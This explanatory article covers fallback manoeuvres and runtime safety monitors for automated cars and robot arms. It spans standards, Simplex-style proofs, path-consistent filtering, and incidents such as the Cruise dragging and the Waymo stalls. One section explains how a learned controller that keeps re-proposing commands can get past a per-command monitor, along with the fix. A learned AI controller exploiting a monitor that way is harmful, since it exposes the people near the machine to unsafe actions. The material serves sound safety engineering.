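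The ISO standard leaves out how a system detects its own failures and how it decides to begin an MRM. ISO says this is because the industry has no general agreement on how to classify the many possible triggers. A car could therefore pass every test of its straight stop even if its monitor starts the manoeuvre far too late. Governments are beginning to set their own requirements. According to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*, China has issued mandatory standards with strict baselines for these manoeuvres, and the rules for Levels 3 and 4 take effect in July 2027.

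### How the fault changes the manoeuvre

BSI gives two examples that call for different responses. A car on a motorway with a minor sensor fault may move to the hard shoulder, slow down gently and switch on its hazard lights. It can still sense its surroundings well enough to change lanes, and stopping abruptly in fast traffic would be very dangerous. A low-speed shuttle in a town might halt at once if its forward lidar, which measures distances with laser light, is damaged. It can no longer reliably detect what is ahead, and at its speed it can stop within a few metres and is unlikely to surprise anyone behind.

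Researchers at Keio University worked through such cases systematically for a motorway in *Minimum Risk Maneuver Strategy for Automated Driving System* (2026). They listed what a car has to perceive for each manoeuvre, then removed sensors one at a time and in combination:

- Without the front camera, the car can't detect lane markings. It should neither change lanes nor try to follow its own, which leaves only a straight stop.
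- Without the right-hand camera, it can't judge whether the shoulder on that side is usable, so it should stay in its lane.
- If the lidar and a radar covering the same area both fail, the car has a blind area in which it can't detect other vehicles at all.

For blind areas, their software assumes that something is there. If the car can't see ahead, the software places an imaginary stationary object where it last recorded the vehicle in front, or 200 metres ahead if there wasn't one. Let $D$ be the distance to that object when the sensors failed, $x$ the distance the car has covered since, and $v$ its present speed. The required deceleration is then

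$$a = \frac{v^2}{2\,(D - x)\,(1 - 0.1)},$$

which would stop the car in 90% of the remaining distance. The software keeps the result between 2 and 6 metres per second squared. For a blind area behind the car, it imagines a vehicle approaching at the speed limit, and usually holds the car's speed for five seconds to give a real driver there time to react.

The two assumptions conflict. In one simulation, the car lost its forward lidar and radar at 25 metres per second, with another vehicle 100 metres ahead and a faster one 50 metres behind. It interrupted its braking three times to give the driver behind time to react, and stopped 1.3 metres short of the imaginary object. A full stop would have left even less room, because the simulation counted the car as stopped once it had slowed to 2 metres per second. The imaginary object is a pessimistic assumption, since a real vehicle ahead would probably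 have moved on. But the result shows that a car may have little room to stop gently when it cannot see ahead and has traffic close behind.

A car's surroundings can prevent a manoeuvre that it is otherwise able to perform. In the consortium's example, a car loses its main power supply in stop-and-go traffic and tries to reach the roadside on its backup battery. If nobody lets it in, the battery may run out first. The software has to abandon the attempt while there is still enough power for a controlled stop. In 2019 the consortium asked standards bodies to work out criteria for when to do this. It also wanted stopped cars to stay in place without power, so that one with an empty battery doesn't roll down a slope.

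### Stopping after the electricity fails

All of these manoeuvres need a computer and electricity. Beyerer, Doll and colleagues, in *General Fail-Safe Emergency Stopping for Highly Automated Vehicles*, built a braking system for the case in which a car loses both at once, for example after a lightning strike. Full braking would be the obvious default, but it could cause a rear-end collision, make the tyres slide, or leave the car on a railway crossing. Their car instead stores a braking plan in the position of a hydraulic valve, and updates it while everything still works:

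1. At least four times a second, a planning program works out how hard the car should brake if the electrics were to fail in the next moment.
2. A motor sets a valve to the corresponding pressure. Nothing happens to the brakes yet.
3. The electronics keep sending a signal, called a watchdog signal, that holds a second valve shut.
4. If the electronics die, the signal stops and the second valve opens. Stored hydraulic pressure flows through the first valve, which stays where it was, and the car brakes at that pressure until it stands still.

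The planning program doesn't know exactly when a failure would come, so it can't optimise a single stop. Let $\alpha_{\text{now}}$ be the present valve position, $t_f$ the moment of failure, $\xi$ the resulting path of the car and $P$ a penalty for collision risk and bad stopping places. The program chooses

$$\alpha_{\text{next}} = \arg\min_{\alpha}\ \mathbb{E}_{t_f}\big[P\big(\xi(\alpha_{\text{now}}, \alpha, t_f)\big)\big],$$

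the position with the lowest expected penalty if every failure time in the next interval is equally likely. The valve takes about 50 milliseconds to move. With an interval of 250 milliseconds, a failure has about a one in five chance of catching it halfway whenever it has to move.

As a car approaches a railway crossing, the plan is to stop before the tracks. Once that is no longer safely possible, the plan changes to gentler braking that would stop the car beyond them. If the first valve were caught between the positions for these two plans, the car would stop on the tracks. Beyerer and colleagues therefore added a third valve, which can bypass the first and apply a constant braking force, such as full braking, while the first valve moves.

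They tested the hydraulics in a Volkswagen Golf with its anti-lock brakes switched off, because they wouldn't work in a real failure either. In 70 stops from about 30, 50 and 70 kilometres per hour, the stopping distance for a given speed and valve setting varied by less than 6 metres. In separate runs with the steering wheel held straight by hand, the car's sideways position had a standard deviation of just under a metre after 90 metres. The design calls for a lock to hold the wheel in place after a failure, but they hadn't built it.

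The stored plan does not account for events after the failure. A car that brakes at 2 metres per second squared from 70 kilometres per hour takes nearly 10 seconds to stop, and its plan was already up to a quarter of a second old when the braking began. The brake pressure stays the same if a pedestrian steps out during those 10 seconds or the car reaches a patch of ice. The tests took place on a good surface, so they did not cover ice. The plan also does not correct mistakes from before the failure, because the planning program relies on the ordinary driving software's predictions of where other vehicles will be. If that software has overlooked a stationary lorry, the stored plan may take the car straight into it.

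It is unknown how much safer such a car would be than one that simply brakes as hard as it can. Beyerer and colleagues say that a numerical estimate would need realistic models of how other drivers react, which they didn't have. They did establish that the stop is repeatable enough to be worth planning.

### A learned driver beside a conventional one

The most prominent design that pairs a learned driving model with a conventional safety system is NVIDIA's DRIVE AV, which NVIDIA supplies for the Mercedes-Benz CLA. Its main driving system is an end-to-end model, a single network that turns sensor data into a planned path. According to NVIDIA, the current version uses Alpamayo, a vision-language-action model like those that control robot arms. A more traditional "stack", or chain of programs, runs alongside it, with separate modules for perceiving the surroundings, predicting what other road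 users will do and planning a path.

In a diagram in NVIDIA's product brief (2025), the car's controls receive either a "validated" plan from the end-to-end model or a fallback plan, with anomaly and uncertainty checks and safety guardrails in between. This is close to the Simplex design, in which the fallback can be as basic as a braking routine. NVIDIA's fallback is more elaborate. It is a conventional stack that perceives, predicts and plans, so it can in principle continue driving or look for a good place to stop.

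That makes the fallback more useful but much harder to verify. NVIDIA describes its conventional stack as safety-certified, but certification covers a stated set of requirements and does not prove that the stack will find a safe path from every situation the learned model might leave it in. Conventional stacks usually contain learned components as well. In its safety report, NVIDIA says that the older, modular generation of driving software used multiple deep neural networks to refine its perception. The two stacks may therefore make some of the same mistakes, especially if they use the same dirty camera. To address this, NVIDIA uses several kinds of sensor and duplicates some of the hardware.

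Cars now on sale offer little evidence about how this fallback performs alone. Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that Mercedes-Benz is introducing its address-to-address driving feature, MB.Drive Assist Pro, in selected Californian cities in December 2026. It is a driver-assistance system, so a person has to supervise it. For systems at that level, NVIDIA's safety report describes returning control to the driver after a failure, and it specifies a minimal risk condition (MRC) only for Level 3 and above. A good safety record for a supervised system would be partly due to the driver's attention.

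### How much of the stop is fixed

Strictly speaking, only the last part of most of these stops is a fixed recovery policy. Engineers can specify and analyse in advance how the brakes will follow a given deceleration. They can also write rules for choosing a manoeuvre, as the Keio researchers did, but those rules depend on inputs such as the position of the lane, the distance to the vehicle behind and whether the shoulder is clear. These inputs come from perception, which in most automated cars is learned and may be the reason the car needs to stop.

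The Keio strategy also requires the car to detect which sensors have failed. The study covers only a complete loss of data, but a camera with mud on its lens still delivers pictures, and software that relies on them may classify the shoulder as clear when a lorry is parked there. The rules would then select the shoulder stop, the most demanding manoeuvre, when the car is least able to perform it.

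One remedy is to let the fallback detect obstacles itself. In the Safe Halt design that Ackermann evaluated, the main software keeps preparing an emergency path, much as in the hydraulic system. If the main software fails, a separate program takes over that path, checks it for obstacles with independent sensing, and adjusts the car's speed. The car can therefore brake for a pedestrian who appears after the failure, which a stored valve position does not allow. However, the design needs electricity. Ackermann's implementation met its requirements in his tests, and he recommends validating it in public traffic. The emergency path still comes from the main software, so whether the car stops in a suitable place depends on the last plan before the failure.

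A stop that relies less on perception may leave the car in a worse place. Stopping in a straight line is the easiest to analyse, but on a bend the car can end up across a lane line. Stopping on the shoulder takes the car out of traffic, but to show that this works, engineers also have to show that the car can find the shoulder.

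## The case for proving the fallback and the switch

Advocates of formal proof want to verify only the recovery policy and the monitor, so their proof must hold whatever command the learned controller sends. With such a proof, a bad learned controller can make the machine slow or useless, but it can't cause the kinds of harm that the proof covers.

Proving the fallback and the switch would also save developers from recertifying the whole machine each time they retrain the learned controller. They retrain often, and recertifying each time would take too long. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, call the promised benefit "separation". The safety case applies to the gate that checks each command, so developers can replace the learned controller behind it without repeating the safety argument.

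### Simplex

Many designs of this kind descend from Simplex. As Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) explain in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, engineers formally verify the Simplex recovery policy, and the verification yields the recoverable set. The monitor leaves the learned controller in charge inside that set and transfers control to the recovery policy when the machine is going to leave the set before the monitor runs again.

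A recovery policy can do something other than stop the robot. In *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, Phan, Yang and colleagues proved that a small ground rover would never hit a stationary obstacle and never run out of power. When the battery gets low, the rover drives back to the last power station it visited. The monitor can set the battery threshold because the return journey is guaranteed to use no more energy than the outward one. But this guarantee holds only when the navigation software is running its own fallback. The mission planner and the navigation software therefore have to switch to their fallbacks together, and a proof about either one alone would not have been enough.

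Simplex can require little computation. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) applied it to mobile robots with a controller trained by behavioural cloning, and the robots stayed safe when the researchers injected faults. The monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the control period.

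Computing the recoverable set is the difficult part. Verification tools usually can't find its exact boundary, so they return a smaller set, which is safe but makes the monitor interrupt the learned controller unnecessarily. Maderbacher and colleagues reduce these interruptions while the machine runs. When the learned controller tries to leave the known set, the recovery policy takes control, and the software tries to prove that the rejected state was recoverable. If the proof succeeds, the software adds the state to the set and doesn't interfere there again. They also complain that many papers assume a verified recovery policy, although Simplex guarantees nothing without one.

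### One more step

The argument behind Simplex is a proof by induction:

1. The machine starts in the recoverable set.
2. Before each step, the monitor works out every state the machine could be in after the learned controller's next command. If all of them are in the recoverable set, and nothing harmful can happen on the way, the command goes ahead.
3. Otherwise the recovery policy takes control. The machine is still in the recoverable set, because the previous check ensured it, so the recovery works.

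The machine is therefore in the recoverable set at every step. The monitor has to check the state one step ahead, because checking only the current state would not detect a departure from the set until the machine had already left it.

Take a car driving at $v = 15$ metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. The monitor runs every $\Delta t = 0.1$ seconds. In that time the learned controller could at worst accelerate at $a = 3$ metres per second squared, which would raise the speed to $v' = v + a\,\Delta t = 15.3$. The brakes respond after a delay of $\delta = 0.3$ seconds and then slow the car at $b = 6$ metres per second squared. The learned controller may have another step only if the gap is at least

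$$d = v\,\Delta t + \tfrac{1}{2}a\,\Delta t^2 + v'\delta + \frac{v'^2}{2b}.$$

The car travels 1.5 metres during the step, 4.6 during the brake delay and 19.5 while braking, so the gap must be at least about 25.6 metres. Braking from 15 metres per second takes only about 19 metres, and the extra distance allows for the delay and one step of the worst possible driving. If the car holds its speed, the learned controller can take three more steps from a gap of 30 metres before the fallback applies the brakes.

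The monitor can work without predicting what the learned controller will do, but the numbers in its formula must be right for the car and the road. The formula assumes that the motor stops accelerating the car as soon as the recovery policy takes control. If the motor kept accelerating the car throughout the brake delay, the car would need 28.1 metres to stop. On a wet road where braking is limited to 4 metres per second squared, it would need about 35.4 metres. A switch proved for dry roads would still let the learned controller continue 25.6 metres from an obstacle, and in the worst case the car would then hit it at almost 9 metres per second, or about 32 kilometres per hour.

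Engineers could always assume a wet road, but then the car would brake 10 metres too early on dry roads and still wouldn't be safe on ice. Even when every number is right, the rule causes some unnecessary stops. The recoverable set is calculated for braking only, so the switch can stop the car when the learned controller was about to steer round the obstacle. Miller and colleagues therefore train the switch by reinforcement learning, with rewards that put safety first. In most of their simulated scenarios, the untrusted controller kept control for longer.

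### Checking a recovery as the machine runs

Proving a recovery policy in advance means proving that it works from every state in the recoverable set, which may be impossible for a complicated machine. However, the machine is in only one state at a time, so the monitor can check whether a recovery works from that state.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design in which neither controller has to be verified. At each step, the learned controller outputs a command, and a second controller outputs a sequence that begins with that command and ends somewhere safe, such as at the side of the road. A monitor simulates the sequence. If the machine stays safe throughout, and would remain safe if it repeated the last command forever, the monitor stores the sequence and the machine executes its first command.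 If the sequence fails the check, or the check takes too long, the machine continues with the previously stored sequence.

The proof is again by induction. The stored sequence is always safe from the machine's present state, and only another safe sequence can replace it. The second controller can therefore be wrong or crash without endangering the machine. The learned controller resumes as soon as one of its commands passes the check. Neural Simplex, a related design, also returns control to the learned controller and combines this with retraining.

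Safety alone is easy to achieve, since a monitor could reject every command and leave a parked robot where it is. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove that the learned controller stays in control throughout if all its commands are recoverable and the other two components are as good as possible.

One simulation applied the design to F-16 aircraft flying towards each other across a circle. The second controller was a set of neural networks adapted from a collision-avoidance system for pairs of aircraft. Without the monitor, two of three aircraft came within 53 metres of each other. The monitor kept all three at least 488 metres apart, more than the required 457 metres. It also brought 15 aircraft across the circle safely, but the closest pair exceeded the required separation by only 15 centimetres. That margin is enough in this simulation because the monitor uses the same model as the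 simulated aircraft, but it would be far too small for real aircraft.

The checks also take time. A laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. At that speed, it could simulate 15 aircraft, one after another, only about 7 seconds ahead in each 2-second control cycle. Allowing for uncertainty adds work because the monitor must calculate all the states that the machine might reach. Mehmood and colleagues did this for seven simple robots in about 2 milliseconds.

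Model predictive shielding works similarly but stores no sequence. In Bastani's *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019), the monitor simulates one step of the learned controller, followed by up to $N$ steps of the backup policy. The learned controller may act only if the backup policy avoids harmful states and brings the robot to a state where it can safely rest within those $N$ steps. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over.

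The backup policy for a running robot has one part that brings the robot to a standstill and another that keeps it upright there. The first part can be a neural network, because the monitor tests it at every step. Only the second part needs a proof in advance.

Unlike a stored sequence, a policy can also respond if the real robot drifts from the predicted path. But the guarantee requires a known, deterministic model of the robot's motion and accurate perception of obstacles. Bastani considers these requirements reasonable for a car, because engineers have good models of car motion and good sensors for detecting obstacles.

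### Fail-safe trajectories in traffic

On a road, obstacles also move, and their movements can't be predicted exactly. In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff handle this by computing everywhere each other road user could legally go over the next few seconds.

The car's ordinary planner, which may be a learned controller, supplies an intended path based on what other road users will probably do. The verification software finds the last point on that path from which the car could still avoid a collision, whatever the other road users legally do. From that point, it plans a fail-safe trajectory in which the car brakes or swerves and ends in a state where it can remain safe indefinitely. The car may follow the intended path only if such a trajectory is attached. If the software can't find a new fail-safe trajectory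 in the next cycle, the car carries out the one it already has.

The distance to a moving vehicle can be shorter than to a stationary obstacle, because the vehicle ahead also needs room to stop. Suppose both vehicles travel at 15 metres per second, the one ahead can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and the car behind can brake at 6 after a delay of 0.3 seconds. The safe distance is then

$$\frac{15^2}{2 \times 6} - \frac{15^2}{2 \times 8} + 15 \times 0.3 \approx 9.2 \text{ metres}.$$

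This assumes that the vehicle ahead brakes. If it crashes into a queue and stops instantly, the car behind will hit it at about 13 metres per second. Pek and Althoff don't count this second collision as a failure of their method, because the driver ahead broke the traffic rules.

*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020) calls this standard "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident, provided that everyone else drives lawfully. In tests on recorded urban traffic, the car executed only safe trajectories, even with a planner that did not account for other road users. Legal safety helps settle who was at fault, but a passenger may care more about whether there was a crash.

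Pek and Althoff also made 127 test drives in a BMW 7 Series, and the car stayed safe in every one. In one test, the planner by design chose random speeds and swung the car from side to side, and the fail-safe trajectory stopped the car just before a foam dummy. The obstacles were dummies or existed only in the car's software, so the tests are better evidence for the manoeuvres than for the car's ability to detect a real hazard.

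To find out how often the software would interfere, the researchers ran it on recordings of a person driving 17 kilometres in and around Munich. On the drive with the most interventions, it would have intervened in 101 of 6,157 checks because it found no new fail-safe trajectory. The researchers judged 47 of these interventions justified, including 26 where the driver was following too closely. The other 54 were false alarms. In 33 of them the software lacked information about who had right of way, in 14 the numerical solver failed, and the remaining 7 came from a single vehicle that drove off the map into a parking area. The longest false alarm lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by about 30%. A learned controller may drive differently from this person, so these rates don't carry over to it directly.

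Gentler braking is more comfortable but leads to more interventions. It takes longer, so the software has to predict the movements of other vehicles further ahead. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) points out that the predicted areas grow with time, which makes the intended path more likely to fail the check.

Predicting only the most likely movements would avoid this but undermine the guarantee. *SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) puts a fail-safe behind a large language model that chooses driving actions such as slowing down or changing lane. It compares the two kinds of prediction on simulated motorways, in three settings with different traffic and 30 runs each.

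| Prediction of other vehicles | Traffic rules in the check | Runs without a collision, by setting | Share of time in the fail-safe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely movement | No | 83%, 73%, 83% | 7% |
| Most likely movement | Yes | 100%, 97%, 100% | 25–26% |
| All possible movements | No | 100%, 100%, 100% | 4–8% |
| All possible movements | Yes | 100%, 100%, 100% | 26–27% |

When the check covered only the most likely movements, the fail-safe sometimes came too late, when no safe action was left. Adding traffic rules to the check almost eliminated the collisions, since one of the rules requires a safe distance, but the car then spent a quarter of its time braking hard. Lin and colleagues attribute much of this braking to the start of the simulations, when the car was usually already too close to the vehicle ahead and so, in terms of the induction, outside the set of states that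 the rules allowed.

### At rest when a collision happens

Engineers can't prove that nothing will ever hit a robot, because a person can walk into one that is standing still. They therefore often aim for passive safety, which means that the robot is already at rest when any collision happens.

Passive safety is much easier to guarantee than collision avoidance, because a robot surrounded by people may have no way out but can usually stop. The monitor only has to ensure that the robot can come to rest before anyone could reach it. But someone who runs into a stationary arm can still get hurt, especially if the arm is holding a knife. A car that has stopped in a motorway lane is also passively safe, even if a lorry is about to hit it from behind.

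### Braking along the planned path

Instead of stopping, a robot arm can move away from the person. Many safety filters do this with a control barrier function, a function $h(x)$ of the robot's state that is zero or positive wherever the robot is safe. The filter replaces an unsafe command with the closest one that keeps $h(x)$ from becoming negative.

When a safety filter replaces a learned controller's command with the closest safe one, the arm can end up in places that appear in none of its training demonstrations. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) tries to solve this by collecting more varied demonstrations. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) explains that the arm can also get stuck at the edge of an obstacle, because the closest safe command doesn't necessarily lead around it. The filter in that work therefore also favours commands that take the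 arm past the obstacle and back to its path.

Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, instead keep the arm on its planned path and change only its speed. Their method, path-consistent safety filtering (PACS), came out in November 2025. It works as follows:

1. The learned controller outputs an action chunk. The software turns the part it will use into a series of waypoints and computes the fastest smooth trajectory through them that respects the arm's limits.
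2. Up to 1,000 times a second, the software takes the next short piece of this trajectory and adds a stop along the same path.
3. It calculates the space that the arm could occupy during that time, and the space that a person or object could reach.
4. If the two don't overlap, the arm carries out the next piece. If they do, the arm may continue only if its energy would be low enough for harmless contact. Otherwise it performs the last stop that passed the check.

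The permitted energy depends on the task. If people and the robot should stay apart, it is zero, so the arm must be at rest whenever contact is possible. This requirement is called passive safety. If the robot has to touch someone, the limit depends on the part of the body. It was 0.265 joules for a hand that could move freely, 0.014 joules for a hand that the robot could trap, and 0.001 joules for an eye.

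The proof assumes that the software measures the position of every moving object to within a fixed error. It also assumes known limits on each object's speed and acceleration, on sensor delay, and on how far the arm can stray from its planned trajectory. If these assumptions hold and the arm starts in a safe state, the induction works as it does for a car.

Römer and colleagues tested PACS with a diffusion policy on three standard simulated tasks: lifting a cube, moving a can, and fitting a square nut onto a peg. They ran 100 attempts at each task with a ball moving around the table.

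| | Cube | Can | Nut | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual robot control, no protection | 100% | 99% | 74% | 91% |
| PACS software with its safety stops off | 92% | 83% | 34% | 70% |
| Control barrier function | 11% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| PACS, one action at a time, no contact allowed | 97% | 26% | 0% | 41% |
| PACS, no contact allowed | 97% | 80% | 30% | 69% |
| PACS, low-energy contact allowed | 93% | 85% | 38% | 72% |

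The safety stops in PACS barely changed average success, which was 70% when its software ran without them and 69% or 72% with them. But the usual unprotected control achieved 91%. The gap between PACS and the usual control probably comes from small errors in converting commands for the hand into joint movements, and it was largest for the nut, which needs precision. A developer who added PACS to this controller would therefore lose about 20 percentage points of success, though not because of the braking.

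The control barrier function did far worse. Planning through the whole chunk also mattered, since PACS reached only 41% when it handled one action at a time. But these figures are for one kind of barrier function and one way of moving the ball, so they don't show that every path-changing filter would do so badly.

The hardware tests used a Franka FR3 arm, with 30 attempts per condition. In one task, the arm sorted red blocks while a person took the green ones. In another, it took blocks from a person's hand. In the third, it put a fork with food into the mouth of a printed face. The controllers were a diffusion policy and SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model tested only on the block handover.

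| | Success without PACS | Success with PACS | Time in violation without PACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, diffusion policy | 77% | 80% | 67% |
| Taking blocks, diffusion policy | 100% | 97% | 32% |
| Taking blocks, SmolVLA | 77% | 80% | 41% |
| Feeding, diffusion policy | 63% | 63% | 85% |

Every attempt without PACS contained at least one violation, while attempts with PACS had none. A violation means that contact was possible while the arm had more energy than the rule allowed, whether or not it hit anyone. In the sorting task, PACS succeeded in 80% of attempts, compared with only 43% for a control barrier function, which often pushed the arm into positions from which the controller struggled to recover.

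These controllers received only camera images and joint angles, with no direct measure of speed, so their inputs are much the same when the arm slows down along its path as when it moves normally. A controller that also received the arm's speed might react badly to the same braking.

The violation-free attempts are weak statistical evidence by themselves. Even pooled into one sample, all 120 attempts rule out only violation rates above about 2.5%, with 95% confidence, so confidence in PACS has to come mainly from the proof. The tests show that a real arm can run the checks in time, at 0.2 milliseconds each, and still do useful work.

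Römer and colleagues leave static obstacles to future work. If someone leaves a box on the planned path, PACS can stop the arm in front of it but can't steer the arm around it.

### When the learned controller tries again

Wan and colleagues found a way in which the learned controller can matter after all. Suppose a monitor judges each proposed command separately and wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe ones. When it rejects a command, the learned controller proposes another. If all the proposals are unsafe and the monitor's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts one of the first $k$ is

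$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^k,$$

which is 40% after 10 attempts and 92% after 50. The learned controller doesn't have to be trying to defeat the monitor. A diffusion policy that starts from fresh noise each time can produce such a series of proposals simply by running again.

The solution is for the monitor to work out the full set of commands it will accept as safe before it considers any proposal. Engineers then have to bound the probability that this set contains any unsafe command. Wan and colleagues prove that this bound is exactly what is needed to limit the risk of executing an unsafe proposal, whatever the learned controller does. The stopping-distance rule already meets this condition if its numbers are correct, because it allows for the worst possible command.

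The learned controller must also have no other route to the motors. The risks add up over time. A monitor that runs 10 times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. For their combined risk to stay below one in a million per hour, each check can have a failure probability of only about 3 in 100 billion. Nobody could measure such a low rate by testing a neural network on pictures. A deterministic calculation adds no statistical error of its own, but the estimate of where everything is can still be wrong.

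### What every proof assumes

All these proofs need a model of how the machine moves, limits on what other people and vehicles can do, and a way to tell where everything is. They also assume that the brakes or motors work, that the check finishes in time or a safe stored plan is available, and that the machine starts in a recoverable state. If one of these assumptions fails, the proof no longer applies, though the machine may still avoid an accident because real conditions are often milder than the worst case. The monitor may not detect that an assumption has failed. On the wet road, it would calculate that a gap of 25.6 metres was enough until the brakes proved too weak.

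Engineers can also monitor some of the assumptions. A car can measure how quickly it slows down each time it brakes and adjust its limits. This helps only if the car last braked on a similar surface. Other monitors check for unusual behaviour in the learned controller without using a physical model, but this leaves no recoverable set to base the proof on.

Like a protective stop, the proof covers only the harms that engineers have listed. Zheng and colleagues recommend setting the monitor's thresholds from both failures found in testing and requirements proved in advance. The test results can extend the list, but only to failures that someone has already found and can describe precisely.

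Perception is the most difficult assumption to remove. Wan and colleagues show that if two situations look similar to the sensors but require different decisions, no monitor can be both safe and useful. Let $\bar\alpha$ be the monitor's risk of allowing an unsafe command, $\beta$ the chance that it blocks the useful command when that command is safe, and $\delta$ a measure of how different the two situations look, from 0 for identical to 1 for perfectly distinguishable. For any fixed way of gathering information and deciding,

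$$\bar\alpha + \beta + \delta \geq 1.$$

Suppose a car in fog has to distinguish an empty lane from one with a stationary lorry in it, and $\delta$ is 0.1. If the monitor may miss the lorry at most 1% of the time, it must stop the car at least 89% of the time when the lane is empty. A radar that detects the lorry through the fog would lower that minimum, but a better proof of the braking routine would not.

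## The case that a stop is not always safe

A stopped car can no longer drive into anything, and many proofs for fixed fallbacks rely on that. Critics of stopping as a universal fallback accept these proofs but point out that other people have to drive around the stopped car, wait behind it or get an ambulance past it. The stop reduces the danger from the car itself but may increase the danger to everyone else by more.

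The usual fallback is for the car to slow down, pull over and switch on its hazard lights. Drawing on reported incidents, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Stopping Fails* that this assumes the surroundings can adapt to a stationary vehicle. Drivers can go round a stopped car on a quiet street, but there may be no way round it on an elevated motorway or near the scene of a shooting.

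### Minimal risk and acceptable risk

The word "minimal" in minimal risk condition (MRC) compares the options that the car still has. Whether a risk is acceptable depends on a threshold that people set separately. Let $A$ be the set of things the car can still do, $R(a)$ the expected harm to everyone from option $a$, and $R_{\text{acc}}$ the most harm that people are willing to accept. A perfect fallback chooses

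$$a^* = \arg\min_{a \in A} R(a),$$

but $R(a^*)$ can still be larger than $R_{\text{acc}}$. Take an invented scale on which the threshold is 1. A car with a failed sensor scores 20 if it drives on, 5 if it crawls to the shoulder and 3 if it stops in its lane. Stopping is the right choice, and it is still three times over the threshold.

Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, build their analysis on the distinction between the lowest available risk and an acceptable risk. They assume that the car always picks the manoeuvre with the lowest overall risk, then ask what happens if that risk is still too high. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, likewise use "safe state" only for a state without unreasonable risk. A minimal risk condition may or may not meet that definition.

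Real software may not even find the minimum, because it can't estimate all of $R(a)$. For example, a car can measure its distance to the vehicle behind but has no information about a patient three streets away whose ambulance will need this lane in two minutes.

The risk of a stop also depends on how long it lasts. Kröger and Brettin cite an earlier proposal to judge a minimal risk condition by how often the car performs the manoeuvre, how risky the stopping position is, and how quickly someone resolves the stop. If a car makes $f$ stops a year, each lasting $d$ minutes, and the chance of someone hitting it while stopped is $\lambda$ per minute, the expected number of these collisions is about $f \lambda d$ a year. Clearing stopped cars twice as fast therefore prevents as many of these collisions as halving the number of stops.

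The best option can also depend on how long the car would have to wait for help. If crawling to the shoulder is as dangerous as standing in the lane for 10 minutes, the car should stay put when help is 5 minutes away and move when help is an hour away. The software has to choose at the start, usually without knowing when help will come.

### Whether a halt in a live lane counts

Under SAE International's J3016, the minimal risk condition (MRC) that an automated car achieves can vary with the failure and the circumstances. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, argued in an essay for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society that this makes the definition of Level 4 circular. If the MRC is whatever state a system can reach, a system that can only stop in its own lane always reaches its MRC and would qualify as Level 4, although a car that stops in its lane when the driver doesn't respond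 has long been the standard example of Level 3.

Smith proposed two terms to replace the one. The attainable MRC is the best state the car can reach given every constraint, including faults in its automated driving system. The expected MRC is the state it should reach given the road and the rest of the vehicle, ignoring any limits of the driving system. He illustrates the difference with three events:

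| Event | Attainable MRC | Expected MRC |
|---|---|---|
| The driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic | Stop in lane | Stop in lane |
| A blizzard or crash blocks a narrow road | Stop in lane | Stop in lane |
| A collision with a deer destroys critical sensors | Stop in lane | Stop on the shoulder |

In the first two cases, no driving system could do better. After the collision with the deer, the car could still physically reach the shoulder, but the driving system can't detect whether the way is clear. Stopping in the lane may be the best it can do, but Smith still counts it as a failure. He doesn't think every such failure deserves blame, but a developer that calls its system Level 4 promises that it will reliably reach the expected minimal risk condition (MRC).

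Smith admits that it is hard to distinguish the driving system from the rest of the vehicle, since a part such as a brake actuator could belong to either. His distinction still gives a useful test for incidents, which is whether the vehicle and the road would have allowed a better stop.

### Cruise: a car that should have stayed where it was

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres underneath it.

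In its recall report, Cruise told NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision and, as programmed, pulled out of traffic instead of staying still. The recall covered 950 vehicles. Cruise commissioned an outside investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The lawyers criticised the company's leadership for failing to tell regulators plainly about the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in the month of the crash, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

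Tandon and colleagues include a case of a pedestrian pinned under a tyre among their examples of harmful stops, and blame the car's sudden halt. In the Cruise crash, however, the pedestrian was dragged because the car didn't stay stopped. A simpler fallback that braked and kept the car stopped would have spared her the injuries from being dragged.

The crash is therefore strong evidence that a scripted manoeuvre can do harm when the software misjudges the situation, but poor evidence against stopping in a lane. Judged by location alone, the kerb is a better place to stop than the lane. The lane is better when there is a person under the car, which the script had no reliable way to detect.

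### San Francisco: working cars that waited for an answer

During the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and emergency workers moved at least two of the cars. At least three cars obstructed the emergency services. One delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and robotaxis got in the way of firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

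The cars were in working order, and many were only waiting for a remote worker's confirmation. The surge in confirmation requests also slowed Waymo's hotline for emergency workers, so those trying to clear the road couldn't get help quickly. City officials told a hearing in March 2026 that one response had taken almost an hour.

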